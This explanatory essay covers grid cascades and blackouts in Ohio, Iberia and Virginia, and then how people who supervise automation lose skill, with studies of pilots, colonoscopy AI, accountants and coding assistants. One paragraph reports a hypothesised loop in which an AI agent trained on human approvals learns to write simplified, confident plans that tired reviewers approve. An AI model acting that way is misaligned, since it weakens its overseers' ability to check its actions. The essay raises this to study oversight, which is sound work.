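Protective relays prevent damage to a grid's lines and generators, but each relay usually measures conditions only at its own location. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, customers keep using the same amount of electricity, and the power immediately shifts to other available routes.

Suppose three lines supply a city. Each can carry 100 units of power and is carrying 80, so the city receives 240. If a relay disconnects one line, the other two must carry 120 each, so their relays disconnect them too and the city loses power. Each relay worked as designed, and all three lines may be undamaged. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads because each part that fails overloads or disables others.

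With n equal lines, each with capacity C, the loss of one leaves the others within their limits only if the load L on each line was originally no more than

L = C · (n − 1)/n.

The limit is about 67 for three lines and 90 for ten. Grid operators follow a version of this rule by running the system so that it can keep working after the loss of any single part, which requires capacity that stands idle most of the time.

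Operators have to apply the rule again after every failure. If the three lines carry 66 each and one trips, the other two carry 99 each and stay connected, but losing either of them would now black out the city. Before that happens, the operators have to reduce the load on each line to 50 by starting power stations inside the city or cutting off some customers. Overloaded lines heat up gradually, so the operators may have several minutes to do this.

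Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers, can also stop a cascade that has already begun. In the original example, the two remaining lines can carry 200 of the 240 units. If an automatic system cuts off a sixth of the city's demand before the relays act, the rest of the city keeps power.

### The alarm that failed in Ohio

Early in the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm function in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any sign of failure, as The Register (2004) reports. Over the next two hours, three of the company's high-voltage lines short-circuited against trees it had failed to trim. None was carrying more than its rated load, but a line sags as it heats up, and each loss put more current through the others. The operators did not know that the lines were out of service. Neighbouring operators telephoned to report signs of trouble,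 but FirstEnergy's staff could not reconcile these reports with what their screens showed.

A few minutes after four o'clock, a relay disconnected another line, Sammis-Star. According to EEPower, this cut the high-voltage route from eastern into northern Ohio and put unsustainable loads on lines in neighbouring areas. The failures spread to New York and Ontario within minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, and that parts of the United States had no power for two days.

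The task force lists the alarm failure among the direct causes of the 2003 blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations rather than to things such as a failed alarm or a tree. The two accounts are compatible, because better tree trimming would have kept the lines in service and a working alarm would have given the operators time to act. The investigators calculated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last line tripped could have prevented the cascade. That is about 2.4% of the demand that was eventually lost.

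Of the four stages of automation, FirstEnergy had automated the gathering of information and left the choice of action to people. This seemingly cautious arrangement made the operators dependent on the alarm, because they had no independent way of seeing the grid. When the alarm failed without warning, their authority to act was of no use. A simple safeguard is a second program that regularly sends the alarm system a test signal and alerts the staff if no alarm appears.

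### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 began when voltage on the grid rose too high. Grid equipment works safely only within a range of voltages, and operators control the voltage mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long, lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less electricity flows.

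ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators. The order of events below also draws on Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the swings but raises the voltage |
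| 12:32:00 | Voltage is still below 420 kilovolts but starts to climb as solar and wind plants reduce their output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
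| 12:33:21 | Protection equipment opens the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Many of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage and brought other plants closer to their own limits. This positive feedback resembled that of the 1987 stock market crash, but relays drove it instead of portfolio insurers.

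Spanish rules had made the loop stronger. Solar and wind plants had to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they produced, whatever the voltage. If a plant produced 100 megawatts and absorbed 20 units of reactive power, a cut to 60 megawatts reduced the absorption to 12, even if the voltage was already too high. Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but several of them reached the required level less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short.

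The grid also had almost no margin between normal operation and disconnection. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440. Some generators disconnected earlier than the rules allowed, or without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass. According to Modern Power Systems, the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, inside the normal European range, when the Granada transformer tripped because of high voltage on its 220-kilovolt side.

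Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have helped. At 12:32 about 58% of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly made the voltage too low, and there wasn't enough time to reconnect them manually. Other measures were even slower. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that the quickest conventional power station available needed about 90 minutes to warm up and had only just started warming up when the grid collapsed.

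The automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant for a different kind of failure. It cuts off customers when generators can't meet demand and the frequency of the alternating current falls. In Spain the underlying problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers reduces the flow on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. The protection on the French border worked much better, and the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance.

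The panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically and having generators respond directly to voltage, which would both hand more decisions to machines. That is reasonable when the whole collapse takes less than 90 seconds, but automatic voltage control can become unstable, as Jenkin's governor did when its correction was too strong. The panel traced the first oscillation of that day to automatically controlled electronic converters in southern Spain.

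### Who was responsible

The experts agree much more on the mechanism than on who was to blame. The Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) stressed in its own account that it had planned the day assuming all generators would meet their legal obligations. Critics can reply that it could not check this assumption and had only 11 conventional units available to support the voltage, the lowest number that year. pv magazine reports that the panel found operators could not see in real time how far generators were falling short on reactive power.

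The panel did not assign legal liability, but its findings leave fault with the operator, the generators and the regulations. More reactive power, either from extra power stations or from better performance by those already running, could have stopped the cascade. Red Eléctrica has denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) drew attention to one power plant that people in the industry had suspected from the first hours, though others have repeatedly denied that it was the origin.

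Missing data make the dispute harder to settle. The panel had trouble getting good records from several Spanish companies, and in October 2025 it still could not explain the Badajoz disconnections or most of those that followed. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* indicates that gaps remained in the final report. Household solar panels are particularly hard to study. Data from two manufacturers show that many switched off as the voltage rose, but grid operators could neither see nor control them.

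The evidence is clearer that too much renewable energy does not by itself explain Spain's blackout. The heavy spinning generators in conventional power stations have inertia, which slows changes in frequency, and solar panels have none. But in the panel's simulations, more inertia would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe's. The way solar and wind plants handled reactive power did contribute, but the rules required this, and equipment that adjusts reactive power in response to voltage is already available.

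### Data centres that leave together

Large customers can also disconnect together, which leaves the grid with too much power. On 10 July 2024 a fault occurred on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, where data centres are concentrated. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then reconnected it several times to check whether the fault had gone. This is normal practice because many faults are brief, but each attempt caused another short dip in voltage. About 60 data centres switched to backup supplies, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

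The data centres had batteries to carry them through a single voltage dip, but many also had a control that switched the whole building to backup power after three dips within a short time. NERC (2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. It is sensible for one building, since repeated dips may mean that worse is coming. But many buildings used similar settings and experienced the same dips, so they switched together, much as trading firms' systems paused together in the 2010 flash crash.

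NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns operators that many voltage-sensitive loads can disconnect at once after a fault, even when the grid's own protection clears it normally. As NS Energy explains, planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but not of this much demand. Losing demand raises frequency because generators are producing more than customers use, and it raises voltage because less power is flowing. When data centres disconnected in 2024, neither reached a dangerous level, but operators had to bring the voltage down. Many of the data centres had to be reconnected by hand, which took hours, according to Data Center Dynamics.

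NERC said early in 2025 that it still had to decide whether large customers should register with it, as power companies do, and whether its standards needed to change. That September it sent the industry an alert with recommendations on connecting and studying such customers. Companies had to respond to the recommendations but did not have to adopt them. NERC (2026) announced a review of cryptocurrency mines, which also tend to stop drawing power from the grid when the voltage dips.

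The events have grown larger. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, recorded a second loss of about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025, though NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800. On 22 July 2026 another line fault moved about 3,800 megawatts of demand to backup power, the largest such event PJM has had (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the standards allow 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres were disconnecting too early.

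The obvious remedy is a ride-through requirement, which obliges equipment to stay connected during brief disturbances. Data centre owners have little reason to do this voluntarily, because it exposes their expensive computers to a small risk and mostly benefits other customers. Varying the disconnection settings between data centres might also help. If some disconnected after three voltage dips and others after six, the grid would lose demand in smaller steps.

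### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total collapse, operators can bring power in from a neighbouring grid that is still working or use a black start, in which a few stations start from their own batteries, diesel generators or stored water and then supply the others. Spain did both, drawing power from France and Morocco while black-start stations tried to build up separate islands of supply.

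Restoring power is slow because each isolated section of the grid has to keep supply and demand in balance as it grows. If a small station is producing 50 megawatts and staff connect a district that uses 60, the frequency drops and the station may shut down. The district's demand is hard to predict because refrigerators and air conditioners that have been off for hours all start at once, and rooftop solar panels may reconnect by themselves a few minutes later. A district that drew 20 megawatts at first may soon draw only 12, leaving the station with too much power.

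The work of restoring power therefore fell to people in control rooms and power stations. They make up much of the grid's fallback, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that can take over when the automatic system stops. Staff had to start the black-start stations, agree which station would set an island's frequency, reconnect customers in small blocks, and match each island's frequency to its neighbour's before joining them. CCOO de Industria, a Spanish trade union, lists reliable communication as the first step, before demand and generation can return. But telephone systems at local network companies and power stations failed during the restoration, although the national grid operators' lines kept working.

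Black-start attempts failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start stations failed to start, and solar generation that operators couldn't control destabilised the isolated sections of grid they were restarting. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after a collapse that had taken less than 90 seconds. Spain's connections to France and Morocco greatly reduced the harm from the failed attempts. If the neighbouring grids had gone down too, those regions would have had to wait for another part of Spain to restart by itself.

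Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, thought the recovery was quite rapid, but the panel still asks for realistic black-start tests at least every three years and at least 24 hours of independent communications. It also wants grid operators, local networks and power stations to practise restoration together, because in a real blackout they have to coordinate a procedure that most have never carried out.

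## What happens to the skills of people who supervise machines

Most of the people who restarted the Spanish grid in 2025 had never performed the procedure before. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, argued that automation regularly puts people in this position. She observed that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operators do the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. They lose the routine cases on which they used to practise and must still handle the rare, difficult ones.

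### The tasks left over

An experienced operator who has to move a process to a new level makes a few adjustments, and the output settles quickly. A beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly, like someone adjusting a shower that responds slowly. Bainbridge wrote that the feel for when and how much to correct fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may control the process like a beginner. Taking over after something has gone wrong also calls for more skill than usual, and such an operator can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction.

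Operators' knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by trying things and seeing the results. In 1983, many supervisors of automated plants had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills that later generations of operators would not have. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

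Monitoring a machine is also difficult. Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but someone must also notice if the alarm stops working. FirstEnergy's operators failed to notice this in 2003. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check each of a computer's decisions if it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least experience on the job.

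### Attention, trust and skill

Suppose a pharmacist checks the doses that a computer recommends, and one day it recommends ten times the right dose. The pharmacist could let the error through in several ways. Because the computer is nearly always right, the pharmacist may approve the dose without reading it. Or the pharmacist may see that the dose looks far too high for the patient's weight, but assume there is a reason for it. Or the pharmacist may want to check the dose but no longer know how to calculate it.

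A supervisor who approves a machine's dose calculation without reading it shows complacency, the assumption that all is well without knowing whether it is. One who accepts the dose despite evidence against it shows automation bias, which *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes as a tendency to favour a system's suggestions over contradictory evidence. One who can no longer calculate the dose shows deskilling, the loss of an ability, in a person or a workforce, because a machine now does the task.

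One way to tell lost skill from inattention or too much trust in the computer is to switch the computer off and ask the pharmacist to be careful. Attention should soon return, and there is no recommendation left to trust, but a lost skill will still be missing. In practice the problems reinforce one another. A pharmacist who approves doses without reading them gets no practice in calculating them, and one who can't calculate them has little choice but to trust the computer.

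In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that ask a person to approve their actions. After many such requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. If developers treat each approval as a sign of success and train the agent on it, the agent may learn to write confident, simplified plans that tired people approve quickly.

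### A simple model of fading skill

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let S be a person's skill and h the share of cases that the person does by hand. Practice builds skill at a rate r, and skill fades at a rate d:

dS/dt = r · h − d · S.

If the person does every case by hand, h is 1 and skill settles at r/d, where practice exactly replaces what fades. Call that level 100%. Now suppose that unused skill halves every two years, and that a machine takes over nine cases in ten, so h falls to 0.1. After t years, skill as a percentage of its old level is

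S = 10 + 90 · (1/2)^(t/2).

The skill of a veteran who does one case in ten by hand falls to 55% after two years and 33% after four, and it tends towards 10%. A recruit who starts with no skill and does the same share by hand reaches 5% after two years and never gets above 10%. An employer whose veterans still cope could easily overlook the recruits' lack of skill until the veterans retire. Recovery is also slow. If the veterans go back to doing everything by hand after two years, they are only at 78% two years later.

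The model uses a single quantity for skill, although reasoning and hand movements may fade at different speeds. It also gives every hour of practice equal value. If the first hours add the most skill, so that skill grows with the square root of h, the long-run level is 32% rather than 10%. A little regular practice would then preserve a much larger share of skill than its share of the work.

In the model, a better machine can lead to fewer accidents even though the person supervising it is less prepared for each failure. Suppose the person practises only on the cases the machine can't handle, and has a chance S of getting each one right. If the machine leaves 10% of cases, the person eventually fails at 90% of them, or 90 in every 1,000 cases overall. If it leaves only 1%, the person eventually fails at 99% of them, but that is only about 10 in every 1,000 cases overall. The loss of skill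 matters most when a single mishandled case could be a disaster.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours. The researchers varied the amount of automation, counted significant errors, and asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight.

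Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director switched off, yet the group's hand-flying had held up well. On the arrival, the pilots left their assigned course once in 48 attempts without these aids and never with them. They missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48 attempts without the aids and 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

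The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. They had to use radio beacons instead, which none of them still practised. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the approach if they couldn't land, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of this and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

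The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and introduced three faults. When an altimeter went wrong, every pilot remarked on it, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters. All five strayed from their altitude, as did seven others. When all the airspeed readings failed, a more complete failure than the one on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times.

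Sixteen pilots are a small sample, and nobody had tested them before they began flying automated aircraft, so the results don't prove that automation caused the weaknesses. The simulated flight was also harder than a real one because the copilot was not allowed to offer advice. But an experiment that Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported in 1971 supports the same distinction between kinds of skill. They trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

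Attention may explain part of the difference between the 747 pilots. They spent 20% of the time thinking about something unrelated when the flight management computer was on, and 5% when it was off. The pilots whose thoughts wandered most made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing keep their skills. But people whose minds wander may make more errors with or without a computer.

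### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on randomly chosen days. To see how doctors performed on days without it, the researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors did all of them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

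The share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The uncertainty range for this fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The study's weakness is that more than the use of AI changed between the two periods it compares. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, writes that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after the adjustment. She also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor takes to draw the camera out while inspecting the bowel. With almost twice as many examinations to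 do, doctors might have inspected the bowel more quickly.

Two other numbers in the study make a simple loss of skill less likely. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. The AI may have been unable to make up for what the doctors had lost, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The doctors had also kept in practice, doing at least 648 unassisted examinations in the second period compared with 795 in the first. If the AI did cause the fall, a change in attention or habits explains it better than forgetting does. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when AI was helping them search.

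A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. The researchers followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 examinations, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better even when working without AI, while weaker doctors' unassisted performance did not change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, suggests that AI can help teach doctors who are already proficient, but notes that the study covered a single centre and that some of its authors had developed the AI.

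Both studies are observational, and neither settles the question. The Polish study covered several clinics, but over a short, disrupted period. The other was larger and longer, but its results may reflect the habits of one centre. In both, doctors still did about half of their examinations without AI, so neither shows what would happen to doctors who always used it.

For patients, any loss of skill has to be weighed against the benefit of the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The share that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI became available and fell slightly elsewhere. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the share from 36.7% to 44.7%, although her own hospital saw no significant benefit.

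Suppose AI adds 8 percentage points when it is on, and past exposure to it takes away 6 when it is off. Patients then benefit overall if the AI is on in more than 43% of examinations. However, Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the unassisted doctors in such trials had already been using AI and had become worse. If so, AI adds only 2 points to doctors' original performance, and it must be on in more than 75% of examinations for patients to benefit overall. In both cases, a clinic does best by never switching it off, but its doctors then get no practice working without it.

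### Learning with an AI assistant

Beginners who train with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. According to Calafiore, an editorial on the veterans' study warned that AI might become a crutch for trainees, hiding their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) lists the study as a randomised trial with 64 professionals. With two equal groups, a trial of that size can reliably detect only a fairly large difference, about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

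Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants used the assistant in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking it to explain ideas, and they learned more than those who let it write the code. That comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

Good work done with a tool is weak evidence that the person has learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they couldn't. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of AI. A fair test would randomly assign people to learn with or without the tool, then give everyone the same task without it, ideally some months later.

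### The accountants who couldn't do the accounts

Fixed assets are things a company owns for years, such as buildings and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its useful life. If a company pays £10,000 for a machine that should last five years, the simplest method is to charge £2,000 to each year's accounts. The calculation becomes harder if the company sells the machine early or decides that it will last longer.

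Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated their work. The researchers' first report, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), explains that managers discontinued the software although it had seemed effective. The replacement was less automated, and the accountants could not do the work without the old software. Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* reports that this caused major problems for clients.

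Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the decline as a vicious circle. As the staff relied more on the software, they became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully. As a result, they understood the work less and had to rely on the software even more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Workers and managers can both miss this kind of decline, because the software keeps producing the accounts.

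The case is valuable because the firm actually removed the tool. But it is only one firm, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the trouble began. The firm also removed the tool during a major reorganisation, which may have caused some of the disruption. Frimpong (2026) argues more generally in *AI Debris* that withdrawing an AI system does not restore the abilities it displaced, but acknowledges that there is very little evidence about what happens in organisations afterwards.

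### Skills that people can afford to lose

Many skills can be lost without harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite changing gears by hand and cursive writing, and note that keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning a useful one. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, accept a similar argument about calculators and mental arithmetic, because calculators are very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually have minor consequences. They think language models are different because they are less reliable and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, the same abilities people need to notice when the model is wrong.

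Whether people can afford to lose a skill depends on what they would have to do if the tool failed.

| Skill | If the tool fails | Can people afford to lose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Someone picks up another calculator | Usually |
| Changing gears by hand | The car needs a mechanic, whatever the driver can do | Yes |
| Accounting for fixed assets | The accounts are still due | Only if the firm can quickly hire someone who knows how |
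| Keeping track of an aircraft's position | The aircraft is still in the air | No |
| Restarting a power grid | Homes and hospitals wait for electricity | No, even if most staff never need to do it |

A skill therefore becomes obsolete only if the tool that replaces it is reliable and there is either a backup that won't fail at the same time or enough time to find an expert. People responsible for a tool's results need some of the skill even while the tool works, to tell whether the results are right. They may not need all of it. An accountant can judge whether a figure is plausible without being able to produce the whole report by hand.

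Another reply is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, often after many steps. This difference makes agents harder to supervise, but people could still adapt. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues give that people aren't adapting includes users' accounts of losing concentration and measurements of brain activity during essay writing. Neither is strong evidence of how well people will supervise agents after several years.

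### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. For pilots, the equivalent is to fly with the automation off. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots sometimes switch off the flight director as well, since a pilot who only follows its bars gets little practice in reading the other instruments. They found no significant link between recent practice and accurate hand-flying, but only two of their pilots had practised with both aids off, so they could hardly have detected one. The pilots did worst at navigation and diagnosing faults, which suggests that airlines should give priority to those skills.

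Operators need simulators when practice on the real system would be too dangerous. According to Bainbridge, a very basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. There is some evidence that such training lasts. Boet and colleagues reported in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2011 that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator.

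The content of the training matters too. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said their airline training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the simulated failures no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Trainers cannot simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for working out what is wrong. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

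Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who work with AI should regularly work without it and rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks. They base these proposals on earlier research and did not test them. The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence on whether such practice preserves skill, because doctors at both the Polish clinics and Okumura's centre did plenty of unassisted work, yet detection fell in one study and held up in the other.

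If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, a clinic that does 100 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without it to keep its doctors in practice will miss adenomas in about eight more patients than if it always used AI. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations instead, but that would not train them to steer the camera.

People can also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The pharmacist in the earlier example would calculate every dose and then compare it with the computer's. This keeps the skill in use and makes it harder for the computer's answer to sway the pharmacist. But it takes more time, and it is impossible when the machine has to act within milliseconds.

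Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses one could be given a break or more training. Bainbridge had warned against a similar idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors only in work that a person reviews before it takes effect, and revealing them right after the review, might reduce that problem.

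Bainbridge thought that when people have a little time to respond to a failure, thoroughly practised responses could gain them more time. No training helps with a failure that does serious harm within seconds. She argued that engineers should not build a process if such a failure would have unacceptable consequences and they can't provide a reliable automatic response to it.

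## Why no one understands the whole system

Training can keep a pilot or a grid engineer good at one job, but nobody could learn all the jobs that an airline or a power grid depends on. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem observed in 1964 that no single person understood all the machinery of industrial society, and that only society as a whole had this knowledge. According to an essay in Eurozine, he also thought that engineers could in theory build things whose structure nobody would understand. The difference matters in an emergency, because the people in charge can telephone someone who has the knowledge they lack, but can only experiment if nobody has it.

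### Facts on two sides of a boundary

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and two large generators lost output soon afterwards. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, fell to 48.8, and automatic equipment cut off about a million customers. Engineers restored their power within an hour, but train services around London took much longer to recover. Dozens of commuter trains of one design had shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz. Drivers could not restart roughly half, so technicians had to travel to those trains with laptops.

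Grid engineers knew that the frequency could fall that low, and the manufacturer's engineers could work out how the trains' software would respond, but the railway had not prepared for the combination. In *Beyond the limits of knowledge*, Judge, Elahi and colleagues call such facts "unknown knowns" because somebody knows them but the people making the decisions do not. They also point out that Britain had added many small generators to its local networks. Those generators may together have lost more output than the two large ones, and some of the grid's practices and software were still based on a system of a few big power stations.

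Programmers routinely depend on knowledge that is divided among many people. Even a simple program relies on libraries of other people's code, on software that translates the program for the processor, and on a processor with billions of components that other software arranged. Programmers can use all of these without studying them, which saves years of work, but a fault that involves two layers may baffle the experts on both. Judge and colleagues recommend bringing together specialists and non-specialists from different parts of a system to compare what they know. This takes little effort because the knowledge already exists, although the organisers have to guess whom to invite.

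### Old layers whose authors have left

Another reason is that the people who build a system leave. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in 1976 that teams assemble large programs over many years, and that most of the programmers have moved on by the time people rely on the program. The James Gregory Telescope in Scotland, which is more than 50 years old, is an extreme case. According to Eurozine, it depends largely on one retired computer scientist who learned the successive layers of its technology in his spare time, and the written records of its modifications are incomplete and scattered.

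Weizenbaum argued that owners of such systems stop changing them because any large modification might break something, so the systems can only grow. Deleting old code is risky because its purpose may not be obvious. For example, a programmer might delete a calendar program's extra code for 1900 and 2100 as useless, since the rule that every fourth year is a leap year works for every year from 1901 to 2099. No test on current dates would reveal the mistake. But keeping old code is risky too. In 2012, a function that Knight Capital had stopped using nine years earlier started running again.

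In *Overcomplicated* (2016), the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman describes how systems grow into "kluges", clumsy assemblies that work. According to *The Rise of the Kluges* (Alexander, 2016), a review of the book, people add features, connect the system to other systems and write special code for rare "edge cases", until even experts no longer fully understand it.

Arbesman's examples are uneven. He treats 8 July 2015, when computer failures grounded United Airlines' flights and halted trading on the New York Stock Exchange, as an early warning. United soon traced its failure to a router and the exchange traced its own to a software update, so neither was hard to explain afterwards, though both had been hard to foresee. Toyota is a better example, though disputed. Outside experts in a lawsuit attributed some fatal cases of sudden acceleration to unpredictable interactions between pieces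 of software, but NASA engineers who had earlier studied the problem for the US road safety regulator found no electronic cause.

Because these systems are hard to simplify, Arbesman suggests studying them as biologists study nature, with experiments and careful observation instead of a complete theory. Alexander replies that biologists also build theories, and that engineers will need both theory and experiment. Netflix experiments on its own computers with a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random so that engineers can see how the rest respond. The worst result is an interrupted film, so Netflix can run such tests far more freely than anyone could on a national grid.

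### What happens between the parts

Complete manuals for every part would still leave out much of what happens between parts. In a system of n parts, each part can form a pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2.

A system with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. Engineers testing one pair a minute, day and night, would finish the smaller system in 45 minutes and the larger one in about 347 days. Some faults involve three parts at once, and 1,000 parts can form about 166 million groups of three.

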